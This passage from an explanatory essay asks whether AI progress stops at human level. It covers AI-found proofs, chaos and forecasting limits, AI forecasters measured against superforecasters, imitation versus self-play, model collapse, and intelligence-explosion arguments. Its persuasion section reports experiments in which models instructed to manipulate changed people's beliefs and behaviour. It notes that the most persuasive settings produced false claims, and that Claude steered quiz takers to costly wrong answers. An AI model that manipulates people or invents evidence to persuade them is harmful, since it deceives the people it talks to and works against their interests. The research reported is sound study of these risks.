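Even here, people contributed the tools. The mathematician Kim Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, points out that the lead paper follows a programme Morrison helped to develop, using objects called lasagna modules that Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Lean verified a different argument, based on monopoles. So the model finished a human research programme and found a second argument for the same conclusion. Its reliance on earlier human work is a weak reason to discount the result, because human mathematicians also build on earlier theory.

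### What these records can establish

A list of solved problems is a biased sample, because companies rarely announce their failures. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than the average of OpenAI's 706 results, because people had named it as a test decades in advance. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. It is less clear how far ahead of people this puts AI, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a separate proof of more than 900 pages. He says the draft is unfinished and has problems, but if he can repair it, a person was close to proving the hypothesis too.

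Results in chess, Go and mathematics at least show that the human level is not a barrier in these fields. Machines approached it, and in games they went well past it with no sign that the top human level was special. Where progress flattened, as in checkers, it did so because of the rules of the game.

Results in all these fields are easy to check reliably. A program can therefore learn from millions of attempts, and people can verify that it has done better than they could. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams, by contrast, raises the possibility that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

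The Riemann proof is a small example of this, since Lean can certify that a proof is valid but not that it is illuminating. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The five-page paper on invariant subspaces shows that AI-generated mathematics can be readable, although the researchers helped write it.

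## Limits on prediction and persuasion

Unlike a mathematician proving a theorem, a forecaster needs new information about the world and may have no way to get it. Some researchers therefore think that in many practical fields the world limits what can be achieved, and that extra intelligence soon stops helping. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that uncertainty accumulates as anyone looks further ahead, until more computing power makes no difference. Because good decisions depend on predictions, he concluded that there is also a fundamental limit on how intelligently anything can decide.

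### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Lawrence's argument is easiest to make precise for chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error ε, and the error after time t is εe^(λt). The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, describes how fast errors grow. If the forecast is useful until its error reaches a tolerance δ, it lasts for

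T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

This prediction horizon, which Ganguly writes with an extra constant, grows only with the logarithm of the measurements' precision. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the horizon by about ten doublings, or 20 days. Extending it another 20 days would require measurements a million times more precise than the originals. A better mind might build a more accurate model, but even a perfect model can't recover information that nobody measured.

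The atmosphere is harder to predict than this formula implies, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A thunderstorm can change completely in an hour, while a large storm system lasts for days. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded modern chaos theory, showed in 1969 that the forecast horizon of such a system might stay finite however small the initial error is. In a standard theory of turbulence, whirls half as wide last about 63 percent as long. If observing the largest whirls allows a five-day forecast, observing whirls half that size adds about 3.1 days, the next size down adds 2, and so on. The total never passes 13.5 days, however fine the measurements become.

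Those five days are only an illustration, but detailed simulations produce a similar result. In 2019, when useful forecasts reached about ten days, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that day-to-day weather outside the tropics is predictable for about two weeks at most. They calculated that cutting the initial errors to a tenth would extend forecasts by as much as five days, but by much less for thunderstorms.

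Within that limit, AI has made weather forecasts better, and they take far less computing power to produce. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional model on 90 percent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Its successor, GenCast, gives probabilities for up to 15 days ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that conventional model, began using an AI model operationally in 2025 and reported gains of up to 20 percent on some measures.

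Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim reported in 2025 that GraphCast could make skilful forecasts more than 30 days ahead, past the two-week limit, when they adjusted its starting conditions by working backwards from the weather that followed. Because the adjustments relied on hindsight, these were not real forecasts. The same adjustments helped a different AI model much less, which suggests that they partly cancelled out GraphCast's own mistakes. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that an AI weather model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A model with that flaw can't show how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable.

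### Could a superintelligence predict a brain?

Heninger and Johnson (2023) wrote *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, to examine what chaos implies for AI. They assumed a superintelligence with unlimited computation. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom because it is so easy, but they point out that a task can also have little headroom because it is too hard for any mind to do well.

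Heninger and Johnson use pinball as an example of chaos. If each bounce multiplies an error by five, twelve bounces multiply it by about 240 million, so an error the width of an atom grows to a couple of centimetres. Quantum uncertainty guarantees some error at the atomic scale. A superintelligence could still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems, just as climate scientists can forecast average July weather but not the weather on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably.

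Heninger and Johnson's most important case is the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically under some conditions but not others. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to affect behaviour. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of behaviour impossible to predict, which would make precise, long-term manipulation of a person harder.

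This wouldn't make people unpredictable in general. Most of us can guess where a friend will sleep tonight, and a salesman needs to know what usually works but doesn't need to predict a customer's next thought. One reader also objected that an AI could be far above people without being omniscient. An AI that could do the work of ten trillion clever, conscientious people at a hundred times human speed still couldn't predict a game of pinball.

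Research on expertise gives some idea of how close people are to these limits. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) begins with evidence that supports Lawrence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked experts' long-range political forecasts for about 15 years and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who usually disagreed about how far to trust experts, both concluded that such forecasts are impossible. They asked how anyone could know what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

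But some people do much better on shorter-term questions. Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union until a given date. The best participants, whom he called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead, although many of them spent only a few hours a day forecasting. This suggests that human forecasters in general had not already reached the limit.

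Sotala also gives reasons to expect that machines could do better than the best people. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. Simple programs could already judge someone's personality from Facebook "likes" slightly better than the person's friends could. Sotala concluded that the limits on prediction are real but that machines could still do much better than people. His evidence better supports the weaker claim that they could do somewhat better, because differences between people don't show how much further a machine could go.

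### Have the best forecasters reached the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI has hardly any room to improve on people at forecasting and persuasion. They consider chess a misleading example because it rewards fast calculation, which most real tasks don't require. In their view, many important tasks, including these two, have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from randomness in the world, and people are already close to that minimum. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools.

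Irreducible error, the error that would remain even if a forecaster knew everything anyone could know, is hard to measure. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. If an event has a 70 percent chance given everything anyone could know, the best possible forecast is 70 percent, and its score averages 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. But nobody can tell from the scores whether the chance was 70 percent or whether someone who had noticed more could have said 95 percent.

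Forecasting tournaments therefore compare machines with people, not with the ceiling. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. Epoch AI notes that no model can have seen the answers in training, because the events haven't happened yet. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

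The human baseline in that comparison dates from 2024, when superforecasters last took part, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of newer questions. It admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the baseline as frozen. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the criticism is fair.

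A further problem with the market questions is that a forecaster could do very well by copying the current market price, which ForecastBench shows to each forecaster. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Market prices may be near the limit of what anyone can know, or the test may be too noisy to detect a small advantage.

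The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct contest, which *FutureEval Spring Results* describes. In early 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions as the bots, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. Metaculus kept the professionals' forecasts hidden so that the bots couldn't copy them. If an event happened, the bots' score on that question was

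100 × ln(bot team's probability/professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the teams were equally good. The table's last column converts each average score into how much less probability the bots typically gave to what happened.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
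| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the summer difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. The professionals still did better as individuals. Four of them beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so including the weaker bots lowered the team's score.

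The human side of the comparison also includes some help from AI. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information. He is a skilled forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He changed his mind partly because a bot can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. When he wrote in August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished Summer Metaculus Cup, which was open to both people and bots.

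Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with the best forecasters but not clearly passed them. But a system on its way to much higher accuracy would also match them at some point. Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), treats forecasting as a good test for this reason. If AI stops improving at the level of the best humans, people may be near the limit on similar tasks too. He expects a decisive answer within two years. De Neufville notes that bots still fail to read some web pages and are sometimes overconfident. Fixing these ordinary faults should make them more accurate, so they probably haven't reached their own limit.

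### Experiments on persuasion

The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests. They complain that in many tests of AI persuasion, being persuaded costs the subjects nothing, or only a small sum such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity. Changing someone's opinion of a tax is indeed very different from getting them to hand over their savings.

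There is now extensive evidence on how well language models change people's opinions. In an early study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues showed about 26,000 people single political messages written by 24 language models of different sizes. They reported in 2025 that the largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. This looked like a ceiling on persuasion, but a written message can't answer the reader's objections.

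Later that year Hackenburg's group published a study of conversations between 19 models and almost 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Talking to a model changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a message by the same model. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and telling it which strategy to use increased it by up to 27 percent. The best strategy was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. With everything tuned for persuasion, a conversation moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, or 26 points among people who initially disagreed. More than a third of the typical effect remained a month later.

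Some of the claimed facts were false, and the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This affects the question of a ceiling because a persuader who can invent evidence can draw on more of it, real or made up, than one who can't.

AI persuaded voters less where opinions were already firm. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with an AI that supported one of the candidates. The AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about 10 points. These results suggest that the limit on persuasion depends heavily on what the listener already thinks, and a more intelligent persuader may not be able to overcome much of that limit.

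Few experiments compare AI with people who are trying hard. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it did about as well as people. This result fits poorly with Hackenburg's much larger study, which is the stronger evidence and found that tailoring arguments to the person had only a small effect.

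Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interests. In their 2025 experiment with 1,242 people, some participants took a quiz and earned money for right answers while a persuader pushed them towards a particular answer. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the quiz takers followed Claude about 46 percent of the time and the human persuaders about 35 percent. They lost money as a result, but they didn't know they were acting against their interests, and the sums were small. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, not professional salespeople or negotiators.

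Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured actions as well as opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues studied nearly 15,000 people and found that talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by about 20 percentage points. Success at changing attitudes didn't predict success at changing behaviour, so the earlier studies of opinion may be a poor guide to what AI can persuade people to do. Google DeepMind tested deliberate manipulation on about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. A model instructed to manipulate could change both beliefs and behaviour, but its success varied between topics such as health and finance.

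None of these experiments got people to do anything seriously harmful to themselves, and no ethics committee would approve one designed to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about persuasion therefore remains largely untested, although Claude's advantage in the quiz counts somewhat against it. Human-level persuasion is already dangerous. Americans reported losing more than $600 million to romance and confidence scams in 2024, and an AI no more persuasive than a good con artist could talk to a million people at once.

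### What an agent can do without a good forecast

A low ceiling on prediction doesn't imply an equally low ceiling on what an agent can achieve. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's investigation used its pinball example to make this point. An expert player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it instead of calculating where it will be after 12 bounces. Similarly, people can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next spring, but they can build a roof that will keep them dry if it does.

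Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the early 1980s, NASA's old spacecraft ISEE-3 had little fuel left. Engineers redirected it with small thruster firings and repeated passes of the Moon, and in 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet. This kind of control requires frequent measurements and corrections, so an agent that can no longer measure or correct a chaotic system soon loses control of it.

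Small advantages in prediction can also add up. Someone who wins 52 percent of bets at even odds might easily lose money over 100 bets. Over 10,000 independent bets of one dollar, the expected profit is $400, with a standard deviation of about $100, so a loss is very unlikely. Alexander reports that the founder of one AI forecasting company said its system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. The advantage came partly from a bot's ability to search hundreds of markets for mistakes every week. But the founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because the system had already taken most of the easy profits and similar bots were competing for the rest.

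Sotala makes the same distinction for planning. No AI could foresee every event and plan for it in advance, but it could revise its plans faster and more skilfully than its opponents, as a strong chess player does without knowing how the game will end. It could also get some missing information by running experiments or buying better data, although some experiments take years.

Opponents can also limit prediction by acting randomly. Against someone who picks rock, paper or scissors truly at random, a superintelligence would win no more often than a child. Real conflicts are rarely so balanced, and an unpredictable opponent may still have fewer resources or worse options.

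Narayanan and Kapoor reply more generally that people can use AI too. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. But they concede that in chess, the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If the same becomes true of forecasting and planning, a team of people and AI may be as capable as the AI alone, but only because the people defer to it.

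## Can a system outgrow its human training data?

Language models learn mostly from human writing. This might explain why AI forecasters have caught up with the best human forecasters without clearly passing them. If training rewards a network for continuing a text as its human author did, a perfect network would reproduce people's mistakes along with their insights, and pretraining would reach the human level but not exceed it.

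Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the primes, but a network given only the product must factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper records outcomes that its authors may not have been able to predict. The training task therefore leaves room for a network to surpass human level, although a network may never learn to do so.

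### The "no human ceiling" assumption

Google DeepMind plans for AI that passes the human level. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list "no human ceiling" among the assumptions behind their safety work. They mean that AI won't stop improving at a task once it matches the most capable person. They give three reasons:

- AI is already superhuman at several tasks, including chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins.
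- AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks.
- The researchers looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the human level, and they found none.

They admit that their evidence for the last point is "somewhat anecdotal", but add that many superhuman systems use methods very different from people's. If the assumption is right, people can't supervise advanced AI unaided, so the plan relies on AI to help check other AI.

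The superhuman performance of AlphaFold and the best Go programs is weaker evidence about language models than it seems, because neither had to rely on human opinion for the right answer. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories, and the Go programs learned from the results of their own games. But Shah and colleagues interpret the current paradigm broadly, to include reinforcement learning and search, so their argument doesn't require systems to surpass people through imitation alone.

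### Learning Go with and without human games

In the classic comparison of imitation and self-play, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned that human expert data may impose a ceiling on systems that learn from it. To test this, they trained two networks with the same design. One learned to predict the moves in amateur games from an online Go server. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by self-play.

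AlphaGo Zero improved by using search to correct its network's first choice of move. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and the resulting choice was usually much better. Training then adjusted the network to give more probability to the moves that search had favoured and to predict each game's winner, so the next round of search started from better predictions. The network played 4.9 million games in three days.

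AlphaGo Zero ended up worse than a network trained on human games at predicting professionals' moves, with 49.0 percent right against 54.3 percent. But it became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to play previously unknown variations more often.

The human-trained network had only amateurs to copy, so the experiment doesn't show how good an imitator could be. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it also used human games and some hand-designed inputs. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. But Master had already won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, so learning from people did not keep it at the human level once it could also learn from its own games.

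### Better than every player it learned from

Imitation alone can sometimes produce a system better than anyone it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on chess games from the website Lichess. Each model was given only the written moves and results, not the board or the rules, and all its games were between players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did no better than the best of those players.

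A model can outplay the people it learned from because averaging removes their errors. Suppose that in some position 60 percent of players find the best move, and the rest split evenly among four different blunders. A model that copies these proportions plays the best move 60 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, such a model can't beat the best of the people it copies. But if the model always plays the most common move, in effect taking a vote among the players, it gets this position right every time.

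The vote fails when too many players make the same mistake. If 60 percent of players chose the same blunder, the model would always play it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the third model didn't improve. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500 player compared with a 2,000 player. They also measured less variety in the stronger group's moves.

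Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, used made-up facts to study this more precisely. They simulated 100 experts, each right about a random 20 percent of the facts and wrong about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly, because the wrong answers varied and so the right answer was usually the most common. The researchers also describe two other ways a model can surpass every source. It can learn to follow the people who write most about a subject, if they also know most about it. It can also combine facts from different people, such as where a composer was born and which river runs through that town.

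These methods could make a model better than any individual, but superintelligence has to surpass large groups of experts, who can also vote, specialise and combine what they know. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not.

### Training on a model's own output

A developer that wants more text than people have written can have models write it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on such text can cause model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and gradually loses information about the original data.

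Rare things disappear first. If each generation of a model learns from 1,000 samples of the last one's output, a phrase that appears on average once in 1,000 samples has a 37 percent chance of being missing. Once it is missing, later generations can't recover it. Errors from the training process also add up. In the long run, a model in this loop may produce almost the same thing every time.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, rose from 20 to 28 (lower is better). By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed a random 10 percent of the original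 data into each round, performance fell only slightly.

Keeping all the old data works better still. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two approaches: replacing the data in each generation and adding to it. They calculated the error exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth has ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, generation n adds 1/n² of the first generation's error, and the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that error.

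*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It finds that in simplified models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data, the harm from synthetic data generally persists unless its share shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025) argues that error can stay bounded even as real data falls to a vanishing share, as long as the old data is kept. The two results are compatible, because a model can be permanently worse than one trained on real data without getting worse every generation. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some types of models still collapse when old data is kept.

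These experiments trained models on generated data without checking its quality. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that filtering out bad output can prevent collapse, even if the filter makes mistakes. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from its own games and kept improving, because the rules of Go determined who won. Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models could do something similar by using extra computation to improve their answers, then training the next model on the results. Model collapse is therefore a serious problem for careless training, but it isn't evidence of a ceiling for systems that can check their work.

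### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning gives language models this kind of check, at least in mathematics and programming. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues questioned whether it teaches them anything new. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

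1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to an invented test with two problems, A and B.

| Model | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training makes this model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the model can no longer solve B. Yue and colleagues found a similar crossover on real tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add abilities.

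Lucky guesses explain part of the crossover. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses will include the right answer about 64 percent of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also right. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems. But guessing can't easily explain the crossover in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

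Other experiments in 2025 found that training can add new abilities. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, and it learned to solve some that the base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. Yiyou Sun and colleagues chose families of programming problems that a base model never solved in 128 attempts. After training for a long time with almost no progress, the model suddenly learned to solve some of them nearly every time. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model several simple operations on text, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for combining two. It learned to combine more than two, which it didn't learn from imitating correct examples.

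In December 2025, Charlie Zhang and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these findings. In their controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added abilities when the problems were just beyond what the base model could do and pretraining had covered the basic elements of those problems. It added little on problems that were already easy or far too hard.

The phrase "already in the base model" also becomes less meaningful as k grows. An untrained Go network gives every legal move some probability, so with enough attempts it would play a perfect game by chance. With about 200 legal moves each turn, it would produce a particular sequence of 100 moves about once in 10^230 attempts. AlphaGo Zero's training only made some of those moves more likely, but nobody would say that the untrained network could already play Go.

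Most of this evidence comes from small models with little reinforcement learning by today's standards. Genewein and colleagues report that the stages after pretraining, which often include reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have begun to use as much computing as pretraining or more. The 2026 proofs show that systems trained this way can go beyond what mathematicians had achieved. Outsiders can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed, because they can't test the base versions of the companies' internal models. The evidence best supports the middle position that brief training mostly improves reliability, while longer training on well-chosen problems can add abilities.

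### The abstraction barrier

Three of the people behind the "no human ceiling" assumption also co-wrote a 2026 report with Genewein, which describes a possible argument of the kind that Shah and colleagues had failed to find. The argument is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from their colleague Alexander Lerchner that systems trained mainly on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones.

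Lerchner bases his argument on a theory of consciousness he set out in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and they count as 0s and 1s only because someone has decided which voltages stand for which symbol. He argues that only an agent with experiences can divide the physical world into meaningful symbols this way. If so, computation alone can't discover new basic concepts. Today's models could only recombine human ones, and they would surpass people only in speed and memory.

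Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with the text containing only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites Tom Zahavy's related argument that language models struggle with the kind of jump that led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

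The thought experiment sets a standard that no person has met. People needed more than two centuries of experiments and new mathematics to get from Newton to Einstein, and a brilliant reader locked in a library in 1650 would have failed too. A fairer test is whether a model could take the next step. Even if Lerchner is right, Genewein and colleagues think the barrier might keep each AI near the human level without stopping a large group of them from becoming superintelligent.

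The philosophical argument also seems to prove too much. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a network on images from YouTube videos, with no labels to show which ones contained cats, and one of its units came to respond strongly to cats' faces. Even if the unit meant "cat" only to the people who examined it, it picked out a useful category, which is what matters for ability.

### Attempts to run the test

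In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the Newton test and found that a network had learned to extend orbits without learning about gravity. They trained it on simulated orbits until it could predict the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law, and the formulas that best described them differed from one group of solar systems to another.

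In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues showed that the training set-up was partly responsible. They represented positions as continuous numbers, added noise during training and let the network see only the most recent positions. The network could then no longer predict by fitting a curve to the whole orbit, and it developed an internal representation of the force. This counts against a strict barrier, although the researchers already knew Newton's law and could choose a set-up that favoured it.

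Other researchers have trained language models on old texts alone. A group in Zurich built Ranke-4B, whose versions were trained on 80 billion tokens with different cutoff dates, the earliest being 1913. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built a larger model, talkie, from 260 billion tokens published before 1931. After seeing a few examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, talkie could write some very short programs. In one case it turned a function that encoded a message into one that decoded it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

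Michael Hla trained a small model on texts from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of some of the experiments that led to modern physics. Its output sometimes included the idea that light comes in definite amounts of energy, but Hla thought the model was too small to reason properly. Telling a model which experiments matter also gives it part of the discovery.

None of these models is a fair test of the thought experiment, which assumes as much text as modern models get. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, more than 100 times as many as talkie had, and far less text survives from before Newton. If one of these models fails, it could simply be too weak. Later knowledge can also leak in. An early version of talkie knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933.

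### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides better evidence that a machine can form concepts that people lack. Earlier researchers had found that chess networks represent familiar human ideas, such as king safety. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people didn't have. They searched for patterns of activity in its network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from slightly worse ones. They kept a pattern only if it was rare in human games and a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples.

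The researchers then taught these concepts to four top grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each player solved chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson. With so few players and puzzles, practice or luck could explain some of the gain. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) uses the study to argue that people will need new words for what AI systems learn.

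AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so it can't have taken these concepts from people. But people gave it the board, the pieces and the rules, and Lerchner could reply that this step needed an experiencing agent. In science, a system would have to find its concepts in raw measurements and then test them. Genewein and colleagues call the need for such tests the "embodied bottleneck". Waiting for experiments could slow AI's progress in some fields, but slower progress would not cap AI at the human level.

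## Diminishing returns in AI research

AI could also stop improving because further gains become too expensive, even if the ceiling on intelligence itself is far away. This practical ceiling would limit anyone with a limited research budget. Where it lies depends on how quickly AI research gets harder and how much of the work AI can do itself.

### Good's argument

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave people far behind.

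The argument works only if a more intelligent machine is also a correspondingly better designer. Chalmers (2010) develops Good's reasoning more fully in *The Singularity* and calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence will have grown nearly 14,000-fold after 100 generations. If the gain instead halves with each generation, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers admits that the argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

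Chalmers found the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability, like the one between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to produce large differences in what people design. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when plenty of easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both objections are fair. Chalmers also takes the more modest position that even a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion if it came with a large gain in speed.

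### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The first is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and fast growth often ends. A famous model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but it is about 8 billion. This is a good reason to distrust any curve extended over many orders of magnitude, though it counts less against a superintelligence that arrives gradually.

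Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. His main evidence is a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. In drug research, a billion dollars led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad says that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

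The figure for chips can also support the other side. Over those 43 years, the number of researchers grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That is about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of researchers. If the chips had been doing the research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as many researchers, the workforce would have grown far faster than the problem got harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, report a similar estimate, that the price of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. They warn that this may be too high, since factories also improved through practice and scale.

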